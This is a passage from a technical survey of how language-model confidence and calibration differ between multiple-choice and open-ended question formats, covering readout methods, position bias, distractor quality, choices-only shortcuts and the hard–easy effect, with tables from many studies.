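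The ECE values are also imprecise. Li and colleagues sorted the answers into 100 confidence groups, and their CARE-MI sample had 344 questions, so each group would hold three or four answers if they were spread evenly. In a group of three answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even perfectly calibrated confidence would differ from it by 0.23 on average. This noise affects every format and can't explain why one scored worse, but it makes a difference of 0.12 hard to interpret.

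Changing the number of options had no consistent effect either. Going from four options to two lowered ECE from 0.492 to 0.280 on a set of English science questions, but raised it from 0.317 to 0.427 on a set of Chinese exam questions. These results come from one older model with an unusual confidence measure, so they are much weaker evidence than Chhikara's results from nine models. Still, options don't always lower ECE. They lower it when they help an overconfident model get more answers right, but a badly arranged list can raise it.

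### Does the ranking of models carry over?

A benchmark could give the wrong ECE for every model and still rank them correctly. The rank correlation between the nine models' open-ended and multiple-choice ECEs, calculated from Chhikara's figures, is 0.83 on SimpleQA, 0.95 on FaVIQ and 0.65 on TriviaQA, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The first two numbers look encouraging in large part because the models differ in accuracy. If all the models state about 80% confidence, the most accurate one will have the lowest ECE in either format. When SimpleQA questions come with answer options, the six most accurate models rank in the same order by ECE as by accuracy, so the calibration ranking adds almost no information.

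TriviaQA is more informative because overconfidence doesn't dominate the results there. Without options, GPT-4o had the third-lowest ECE and QwQ-32B the seventh. With options, GPT-4o was sixth and QwQ-32B second, although GPT-4o was still more accurate. Someone choosing between the two for their calibration would therefore have chosen differently depending on the format. However, many of the ECE differences between models were only 0.01 or 0.02 on a set of 1,000 questions, so some of the changes in rank are probably noise.

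Even the ranking of models by accuracy can change with the format. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings lasting from ten minutes to more than two hours, and asked 1,080 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Other language models graded the open-ended answers against a list of criteria, giving partial credit. The table shows the results for the five commercial models on questions they answered in both formats.

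| Model | Correct with options (%) | Open-ended score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 68.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0 | 41.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash ranks fourth in accuracy with answer options and first without them. The study didn't measure confidence, but if all five models stated the same confidence, Qwen3.5-Omni Plus would appear the least overconfident with the options and Gemini 3 Flash would appear the least overconfident without them.

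### Are they the same questions?

Averages can also hide changes in which questions a model gets right. Huang and colleagues counted an open-ended score of at least 0.8 as a pass and one of at most 0.2 as a fail, and set aside the 39% of answers in between. The remaining answers fall into four groups, shown as percentages of the total.

| | Passed open-ended | Failed open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 21 | 19 |
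| Wrong with options | 6 | 15 |

In these clear cases, the models chose the right option 66% of the time and passed the open-ended version 44% of the time. They failed the open-ended version of nearly half the questions they got right in multiple choice. Guessing explains only part of this, because the models chose correctly on 56% of the questions they failed open-ended, more than twice the chance rate. The options themselves gave some help, since GPT-5.4 got 41% of the full set right from the questions and options without hearing the recordings.

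One question asked when the first customer in a recording begins to speak. All five models picked 08:12 from four options. None gave that time when asked without options, although two quoted the customer's exact opening words. Those two had found the right moment in the conversation but couldn't say when it occurred. A model could be justifiably confident in its choice here and still have no basis for confidence in a time it had to supply.

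On a question that asked for a summary, by contrast, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options. The average gap between formats also depended on the type of question. For locating events in time, open-ended scores were only 53% of the multiple-choice scores, while counting scores were poor in both formats and barely changed. No single deduction could therefore turn confidence in a choice into confidence in a written answer. A correction for guessing that suited the counting questions would leave a model far too confident about when events happened.

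Huang and colleagues measured the agreement between formats with an AUC, calculated like AUROC. This AUC is the probability that a question the model got right with options has a higher open-ended score than one it got wrong. It was 0.65 for the five models together, ranging from 0.61 for Qwen3.5-Omni Flash to 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This limits how useful multiple-choice confidence could be for open-ended answers, even if a model knew exactly which of its choices were correct. If it reported 100% confidence in those choices and 0% in the others, its AUROC on the multiple-choice test would be 1. If it reported the same numbers for its open-ended answers, its AUROC in the clear cases would be only about 0.61. Confidence with more levels could do better, for instance if the model were less sure of choices it made by elimination.

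Li and colleagues found a similarly modest correlation when they asked models 100 of the CARE-MI questions in both formats and had people grade the written answers. The correlation between being right in one format and being right in the other was 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for the smaller ChatGLM-6B, compared with 0.23 in Huang and colleagues' clear cases. The two studies differ widely in subject, language and models, but in both, answering correctly with options only modestly predicted answering correctly without them.

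### Can a model judge an answer it wrote?

Researchers can also measure confidence on the open-ended answers themselves and test whether it works as well as letter probabilities do on multiple choice. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 with two measures.

*P(True)* measures a model's confidence in its own answer. The model first writes an answer, then receives the question again with that answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". This turns an open-ended answer into a two-option question, so the confidence no longer depends on how the answer is worded. Unlike an ordinary list of options, the two-option question doesn't reveal the correct answer, because the only candidate is the one the model produced.

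*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has given an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it on how often the model's own sampled answers to each question were right.

P(True) gave encouraging results on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks. It improved with model size, and also when the model was shown several of its own sampled answers before judging one. P(IK) worked well on the kinds of questions it was trained on. On new kinds of tasks, it still helped to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its calibration was weak. For example, the model might be more likely to correctly answer a question with a P(IK) of 0.7 than one with 0.4, without having a 70% chance of getting it right.

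Later studies got worse results with P(True). Müller and colleagues compared it with three other measures on long scientific answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, and only the share of repeated attempts that reached the same final answer was well calibrated. Some of their results also suggest that poor calibration on multiple choice doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration on open-ended answers. In most model families, training to follow instructions pushed nearly all the probability onto a single letter, but agreement among long answers remained well calibrated. They used one set of school mathematics problems in both formats, but measured confidence differently for letters and worked answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the options.

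### MMLU without its options

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, removed the options from MMLU and asked LLaMA and Mistral models to answer in their own words. On the original questions, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better in more capable models. On the open-ended version, perplexity (how improbable a text is, adjusted for its length) was generally a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, and it was no better in more capable models.

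Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to directly testing whether confidence ranks questions equally well in both formats, and the result is discouraging. But the confidence measure changed along with the format. Unlike letter probabilities, perplexity depends on how an answer is worded. The models may therefore have had the same information about their own knowledge in both formats, with perplexity failing to capture it.

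Kapoor and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence, using either a true/false question much like P(True) or a request for a percentage. Both methods were poorly calibrated on the open-ended questions. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, though their AUROC was slightly higher.

All of these open-ended results are somewhat uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether each answer matched the correct one. On five MMLU subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' estimates by 8.7 points on average, compared with 16.8 points for a simple search for the correct text. If such an error always went in the same direction, it would change a model's apparent overconfidence by the same amount, which is too small to explain a drop like GPT-4o's on SimpleQA but could easily reverse a close comparison between two models.

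### Does training on one format help with the other?

Kapoor and colleagues then trained models to predict whether an answer was correct, using the models' own graded answers. Training on about a thousand examples was enough to beat the untrained methods. The researchers compared a *probe*, a small network that reads the language model's internal state without changing it, with *LoRA*, which adjusts the language model itself by training a small number of added parameters.

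To test whether this skill depended on the format, they trained it on either the multiple-choice or the open-ended version of MMLU and tested it on the other. It transferred less easily from multiple choice to open-ended answers than the reverse. A probe trained on multiple choice did not generalize well to open-ended answers. LoRA combined with a prompt asking whether the answer was correct did almost as well as it did after training on the target format, and better than a probe trained on open-ended answers.

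So training on multiple-choice data can help a model judge its open-ended answers, if the training is allowed to change the model. This doesn't show that a multiple-choice calibration score predicts open-ended calibration. The trained model is given the written answer and makes a new judgment of it, and the researchers used a small set of held-out examples to rescale its confidence before calculating ECE. An ordinary benchmark score involves neither step.

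A harder test used 62 easy programming problems, though the training data contained no programming. Each pair in the table gives the result for the untrained true/false question first, then for the trained LoRA version.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.70 |

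AUROC improved for every model, but ECE improved for only one and became slightly worse for the other two. As with P(IK) two years earlier, the ranking of answers by confidence carried over to a new task better than the scale did. The numbers are rough, since 3.2% of 62 problems is just two correct solutions. The pattern is still plausible, because only the scale has to match the accuracy on the new task. Someone could correct the scale with a few hundred graded answers from that task, but this adjustment can't create a ranking if the confidence scores don't already provide one.

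But better ranking doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. Mistral models were often better than a LLaMA model at predicting whether the LLaMA model's own answers were correct. Kapoor and colleagues also trained a version with the model's answers replaced by unrelated wrong ones and the original right-or-wrong labels kept. This version could learn only which questions tended to cause errors, yet it did about as well as a probe. Training on the real answers worked significantly better, so judging the answer mattered too. Part of what carries over between formats is therefore knowledge of which questions are hard, which another model can supply just as well.

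## How much depends on the way confidence is read out of the model?

Many comparisons between formats also change how confidence is measured. Researchers usually use the probability the model assigns to an option's letter as its confidence on a multiple-choice question, then switch to stated percentages, perplexity or repeated sampling when they remove the options. These measures can give very different numbers for the same answer, so an apparent effect of the options may come from the change in measure.

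### Reading a letter's probability

A letter probability covers only the first token after the prompt, and the model could also begin its reply with "Sure" or "Let's think step by step". He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, therefore split the probability into two factors:

P(letter) = P(letter, if the reply starts with a letter) × P(reply starts with a letter)

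Suppose a model is 80% sure of B but would start only half of its replies with an answer letter. B's raw probability is then 0.40, so the model looks underconfident for a reason unrelated to the question. Dividing by the total probability of all the answer letters restores 0.80. He et al. observed this underconfidence in pretrained Llama models, and a few worked examples in the prompt largely removed it.

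Even a space before the answer letter can change the measured confidence, because "B" and "B" with a space in front are usually different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models. Reading the token with the space lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU from 0.074 to 0.017, but raised that of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 0.039 to 0.049. It also moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of that Llama model in accuracy. Such checks need the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which companies don't provide for their proprietary models.

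A chat model's first token may not match the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the option letter read from the first token was a very poor guide to the written answer, and was biased more strongly toward particular options than the written answer was.

### Preferences for a position

Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right, but a bias toward the letter A doubles the weight it gives that option. The model gives A a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.20 each. It picks A with 40% confidence and is right 25% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If researchers move each option through all four positions and average its probabilities, every option averages 0.25.

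Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much answer position still matters in recent models. They ran MMLU four times, putting the correct answer in the same position on every question in a run. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Letter only | Letter only, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
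|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The gap shrank for most models when they reasoned before giving the answer letter, though not for GPT-5.2. Results in English may not hold in other languages, since GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with reasoning. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the models' confidence changed with position.

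Moving the correct answer between positions can also show whether a model is responding to content at all. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies this test to legal questions, showing models only the answer options. A model that chose purely by position would average exactly 25% accuracy over the four placements, however strong its preference. Amazon's Nova Pro favored a position, and its average of 27.1% was indistinguishable from chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and beat chance by the widest margin, so it must have found clues in the options.

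### Reasoning before the letter

A letter's probability is harder to interpret as confidence when the model reasons before answering. After the model has written several sentences in favor of C, it will almost certainly answer C. The probability of C then depends heavily on those sentences, which may be wrong.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer MMLU both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the selected letter in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. On questions where a model chose the same option both ways, its accuracy was necessarily the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for LLaMA3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full test, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11, probably because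 reasoning also made it more accurate.

In one case, the model had to choose which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then correctly chose it as the one that isn't. The model's confidence was about ten points higher than when it answered directly, even though its reasoning contradicted its choice.

### Reading confidence in a written answer

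When options have no letters, the probability of an answer is divided among its possible wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) proposed a correction that divides an option's probability after the question by its probability in that kind of task generally. This helps rank options, but the ratio can exceed 1, so researchers can't test its calibration directly.

Stated percentages avoid this division, but they often vary too little to be useful. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five models mostly stated confidence above 0.90 on 10,000 reasoning problems, though their accuracy differed considerably. Agreement among sampled answers also avoids the wording problem if researchers group the answers by meaning, but it depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. *The Well-Tempered Classifier*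 (2026) notes that users typically adjust temperature by hand to make text more or less varied.

### One answer, several confidences

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much the readout alone can change a comparison. They gave five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions without answer options from four datasets, and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and recalculated only the answer's token probability, averaging over tokens so that long answers weren't penalized.

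The table compares the token probability of the same answers when they follow the question alone and when they follow the prompt that produced them. The values are averaged over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Readout | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
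| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two token readouts have almost the same ECE but err in opposite directions. Average token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Judged by AUROC, stated confidence ranks answers better than token probability after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt.

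The ECE difference between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 with the bare question, and changing the context moved it by 0.287. Which of the two was better clearly switched in eight of the 20 combinations when measured by ECE, and in eight when measured by AUROC. Other choices changed the ECE difference less. Using only the answer's first token moved it by about 0.05, and using another formula for calibration error moved it by less than 0.03. Stricter grading moved it by 0.18 with the bare question, but hardly at all with the original prompt.

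Measured confidence also depends on which answer string is used. When Kim and Kang measured token confidence on the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the average under the original prompt fell by 0.458. This no longer tests calibration, because the probability is for the reference answer while the grade is for the model's answer.

Most of the effect of context came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A likely reason is that the model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word reply has a low probability even when the model can answer correctly.

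On two of the datasets, Kim and Kang also showed the options and scored the letters. Changing the context then moved the AUROC difference by only 0.043, compared with 0.189 for open-ended answers. Most of this apparent stability may come from the prompt's instruction rather than the options, because even the simplest multiple-choice prompt told the model to reply with just a letter. When the open-ended comparison also started from a prompt with a short-answer instruction, the shift was only 0.050. Under ECE, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, still shifted by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two multiple-choice sets.

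### Confidence in an answer from someone else

Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked six open models how confident they were that an MMLU answer was correct, placing the same answer either in the model's own turn of a conversation or in the user's message.

Confidence in the model's "own" answers was higher by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The paper's summary gives the difference as "up to 26%", but it was larger for some models, reaching 46 points for Qwen3-30B on the verbal scale. GPT-5.2's differences were smaller, at 8, 11 and 22 points respectively.

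The researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, including those it would have rejected, so the effect seems to come from where an answer appears. The wording may also contribute, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the totals were 198% to 315% when the options were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

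This bias can distort a comparison between formats because the test writer supplies the listed options, while the model writes the open-ended answers. If researchers ask for confidence with the listed options in the user's message but the open-ended answers in the model's own turn, the open-ended format will look more overconfident even if the list had no effect. The bias remains when the options are removed, and was still 8 to 20 points on an open-ended version of MMLU.

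The wording of a supplied answer also matters. Kim and Kang found that models gave 11 points more confidence to a dataset's main form of a correct answer than to an accepted alternative. The difference in confidence between a correct answer and another model's wrong answer was only about 6 points. A test writer could therefore change a model's confidence in an option by rephrasing it.

### What post-training does to letter probabilities

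Letter probabilities are usually better calibrated before a model receives chat training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this training. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.13, and adding the markers that separate turns in a chat raised ECE by another 0.03. ECE rose most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.06 to 0.42.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining tends to remove gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that follows, and a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce this penalty by lowering its confidence. Training that rewards preferred replies doesn't have the same effect.

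Two studies measured the calibration of Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B, using different readouts. One, by He and colleagues, used the probabilities of the answer letters, and the other, by Nakkiran and colleagues, used agreement among sampled open-ended answers. In both, the model stayed largely calibrated after training on example replies but became much less calibrated after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The damage is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of using letters. Training on example replies can also do harm, though, since He and colleagues saw confidence rise at every stage of training in a model based on Llama.

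Kadavath and colleagues (2022) applied a fixed flattening. They raised each probability to the power 1/*T*, with a temperature *T* of 2.5, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Letter probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.68, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11. This is equivalent to a sharpness of 0.4 in LLM-NRM. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and a confident wrong answer receives the same correction as an equally confident right one. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

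### Does the signal reflect self-knowledge?

A model could also learn to report its confidence directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and compared the predictions with a second quantity:

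Consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities / log of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

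On topics left out of training, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training. Part of this improvement may come from the change of readout, since the trained predictions came from a probe rather than from stated confidence.

The average combines two different results. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, even on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

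Yax and colleagues attribute this to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic problems were similar to those in training, while the medical questions covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed the consistency of their answers. The models seem to have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of questions, and to have relied elsewhere on how concentrated their answers were.

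Consistency is real information about the model's own state, but it can't be used to detect mistakes the model makes reliably. It also rises when a weak distractor replaces a strong one. The study tested only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models might learn something better.

Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which can't be explained by knowing how hard the questions are in general.

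High accuracy can make self-knowledge look better than it is. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models open-ended trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. A model that gets 90% right can reach 90% agreement by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

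*d*′ = *z*(share of "yes" when right) − *z*(share of "yes" when wrong)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a *d*′ of 0 means performance no better than chance. The table shows three commercial models, with the shares of "yes" answers calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct (%) | Agreement (%) | "Yes" when right (%) | "Yes" when wrong (%) | *d*′ |
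|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 95 | 77 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 90.7 | 97 | 88 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2 | 81.9 | 84 | 53 | 0.95 |

All three models would have had higher agreement if they had always answered "yes" when asked whether they knew the answer. Gemini has the highest agreement but the lowest *d*′, because it also answered "yes" for 88% of the questions it got wrong. Claude's *d*′ is the highest, though only negligibly above GPT-5.2's, and its agreement is the lowest.

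Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 3B to answer correctly and predict its success. Its *d*′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, above all three commercial models, although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly. A model could raise its *d*′ by recognizing which questions look difficult. To check for this, the researchers taught models invented facts before the training. After it, the models were also better at judging whether they knew those facts.

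### Changing only the options

To isolate the effect of the options, researchers should ask a model the same questions first without the options and then with them. The model should write out its answer both times, because letter probabilities are available only in the multiple-choice format. Stated percentages, P(True) and agreement among samples work in both formats. The instructions, the amount of reasoning, the turn in which the answer appears and the grading rule should also stay the same, and the correct option should appear equally often in each position.

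A model often changes its answer when it sees the list of options, so this design measures the combined effect on answers and confidence. Chhikara's experiment comes close to this design, because the models stated a percentage in both formats. To measure the effect on confidence alone, researchers would also have to keep the answer fixed. They could take the answer a model wrote without options and ask how confident it is in that answer, first without the list and then with it.

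The answer's grade can't change between these two questions, so any difference in ECE must come from the confidence. Confidence should fall to zero if the answer isn't on a list guaranteed to contain the correct one, and should usually rise if the answer is on the list, as it did from 0.30 to 0.50 in the earlier example.

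## How does the quality of the wrong options inflate or hide confidence?

A model that renormalizes its probabilities over the listed options should be more confident when the wrong options are poor, because it is more likely to be right. In practice, accuracy often changes much more than confidence, so the same model can look underconfident with one set of wrong options and overconfident with another. Some wrong options are so easy to recognize that a model can find the correct answer without reading the question.

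### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half. The table gives the percentage correct on questions the model hadn't seen in training.

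| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 2 | 50 | 83 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 51 |

Two of these benchmarks are attempts to repair older ones. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could often find the correct answer by picking the option least like the others, so its creators released a version with only one wrong option. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, and untrained models did worse on it than on HellaSwag when answering without the question. After training, however, Qwen3-4B did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which suggests that removing the cues researchers know about can leave others in place.

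Models can also do this without special training. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than always choosing the most common answer would have, by up to 33 percentage points.

### Why ten options didn't remove the shortcut

MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's answer lists from four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional distractors. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but accuracy with only the options shown rose from 39% to 41%, which is between what random guessing would achieve with three options and with two.

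The trained model probably learned to recognize GPT-4 Turbo's writing. If it could discard all six additional distractors, it would have four options left and might do about as well as on MMLU. The scores of 39% and 41% fit this explanation, though the two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same questions. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different families give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, so a classifier might recognize distractors from several models in the same way.

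Authorship can't be the only cue. Chandak and colleagues also tested a replica of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions, correct answers and distractors from source documents. Accuracy without the question was 61%, even though the same model wrote both the right and wrong options. Perhaps the correct answers read like text from a document and the distractors seemed made up.

Model-written distractors can have other faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check benchmarks against rules for writing exam questions. The share of questions flagged for implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share flagged for more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question with two correct answers asked how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key was "zero",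 but "does not change" was listed as a wrong option. Implausible distractors make a test easier and a second correct answer makes it harder, so a benchmark's average accuracy can hide both faults.

Not all model-written distractors are weak. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a study of social reasoning about young children, included some questions with one distractor written by a human expert and two by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the human's distractor 22% of the time and each of Qwen's 39% of the time on average. Some of Qwen's distractors may have been defensible answers, since the study didn't establish that every distractor was wrong. A distractor that tempts a model reading the question can also have a style that a trained classifier easily recognizes.

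The usual correction for guessing could be badly wrong if a model can find right answers from the options alone. Suppose a model gets 60% of MMLU-Pro right. With a chance rate of 10%, the correction implies that it knows (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 56% of the answers. But if it could get 41% right from the options alone whenever it didn't know the answer, the correct figure would be (0.60 − 0.41) / 0.59 = 32%.

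### Do models use the shortcut when they can see the question?

The second calculation assumes that a model exploits the options as well as the trained classifier does. Without training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% of MMLU-Pro right from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model able to use such a shortcut may not use it when it also sees the question.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 questions from six commonsense benchmarks, paired so that both questions in a pair had the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A model that ignored the question would give the same answer both times and get exactly one right. The 12 models they tested ranked almost the same as on the original questions, with a Kendall correlation of 0.88 or 0.91 depending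 on the number of worked examples in the prompt. No model's high rank therefore depended mainly on answering from the options alone.

Models can also use relevant knowledge to answer correctly without seeing the question. In their study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC's school science questions right from the options alone. Models sometimes tried to reconstruct the missing question from the options. In a sample of written reasoning, these reconstructions matched the real ARC question in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% where it chose wrongly. When models relied on superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, they answered wrongly more often.

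The *BenchMarker* audit therefore counted a shortcut only when models found the correct answer but failed to reconstruct the question. This reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions with a shortcut from 83% to 6%. The 6% may be too low, because the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, and a model could have remembered a question instead of working it out. But removing the remaining shortcut questions left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Those questions weren't easier either. Across the benchmarks, models averaged 73% accuracy on them and 77% on the rest.

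Other results suggest that superficial cues still matter when the question is visible. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that lengthening the correct option raised scores and lengthening a wrong one lowered them, in models from 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Balepur and colleagues found that when GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R answered SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions without reasoning, they did about as well with the question hidden as with it shown. Seeing the question helped these models more when they reasoned.

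The ranking studies are good evidence that the shortcut doesn't determine which model comes first. They are weaker evidence about calibration, which depends on each model's accuracy, not its rank. If the options raised every model's accuracy by ten points, the ranking would stay the same, but a model that had been overconfident by ten points would appear calibrated.

Test writers can remove some cues by making the options more alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question, which was about exothermic reactions. It chose the car engine, the right answer, because the others belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

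### Plausibility decides the direction of the error

Suppose a model reports 75% confidence on every question. Like the model in the earlier guessing example, it knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If strong distractors leave it guessing among all four options on the other 60, it scores 55%. With weaker distractors, it might rule out all three wrong options on 40 of those 60 questions and two on the remaining 20, which would raise its score to 90% (40 + 40 + 10).

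The model is overconfident by 20 points on the test with strong distractors and underconfident by 15 points on the test with weak ones. On a test with four weak-distractor questions for every three strong-distractor ones, its accuracy would be exactly 75% and its ECE would be zero, so the same model can appear badly or perfectly calibrated depending on the mix of distractors.

Weak distractors are easy to produce by accident. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes two ways of adding options to the same open-ended questions. One reuses answers from other questions, so a question about a European country can get distractors that aren't places. The other asks a language model for plausible alternatives. Distractors written to be plausible can still be easy to rule out. The prompt that Chhikara used to write distractors for SimpleQA gave Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux as examples of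 good wrong answers for the capital of France. All three are French cities, but few models would assign them much probability.

### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists call the tendency to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones the *hard–easy effect*. It appears when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, and the model that always reports 75% is the extreme case. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) describes an experiment in which people underestimated their chances at an easy first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated their chances at the harder levels.

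Michael and colleagues studied this effect in 11 language models and preregistered their plan, publishing it before they analyzed the results. The table shows accuracy and average stated confidence, in percent, on their three multiple-choice sets: SciQ (science questions), SAT-EN (reading comprehension) and LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school admission test).

| Question set | Eleven models, average | GPT-4o | o3 |
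|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96.2 / 91.0 | 96.9 / 92.0 | 98.1 / 82.7 |
| SAT-EN | 94.4 / 82.0 | 93.1 / 79.4 | 97.7 / 75.6 |
| LSAT-AR | 58.6 / 84.0 | 36.0 / 85.6 | 96.5 / 81.5 |

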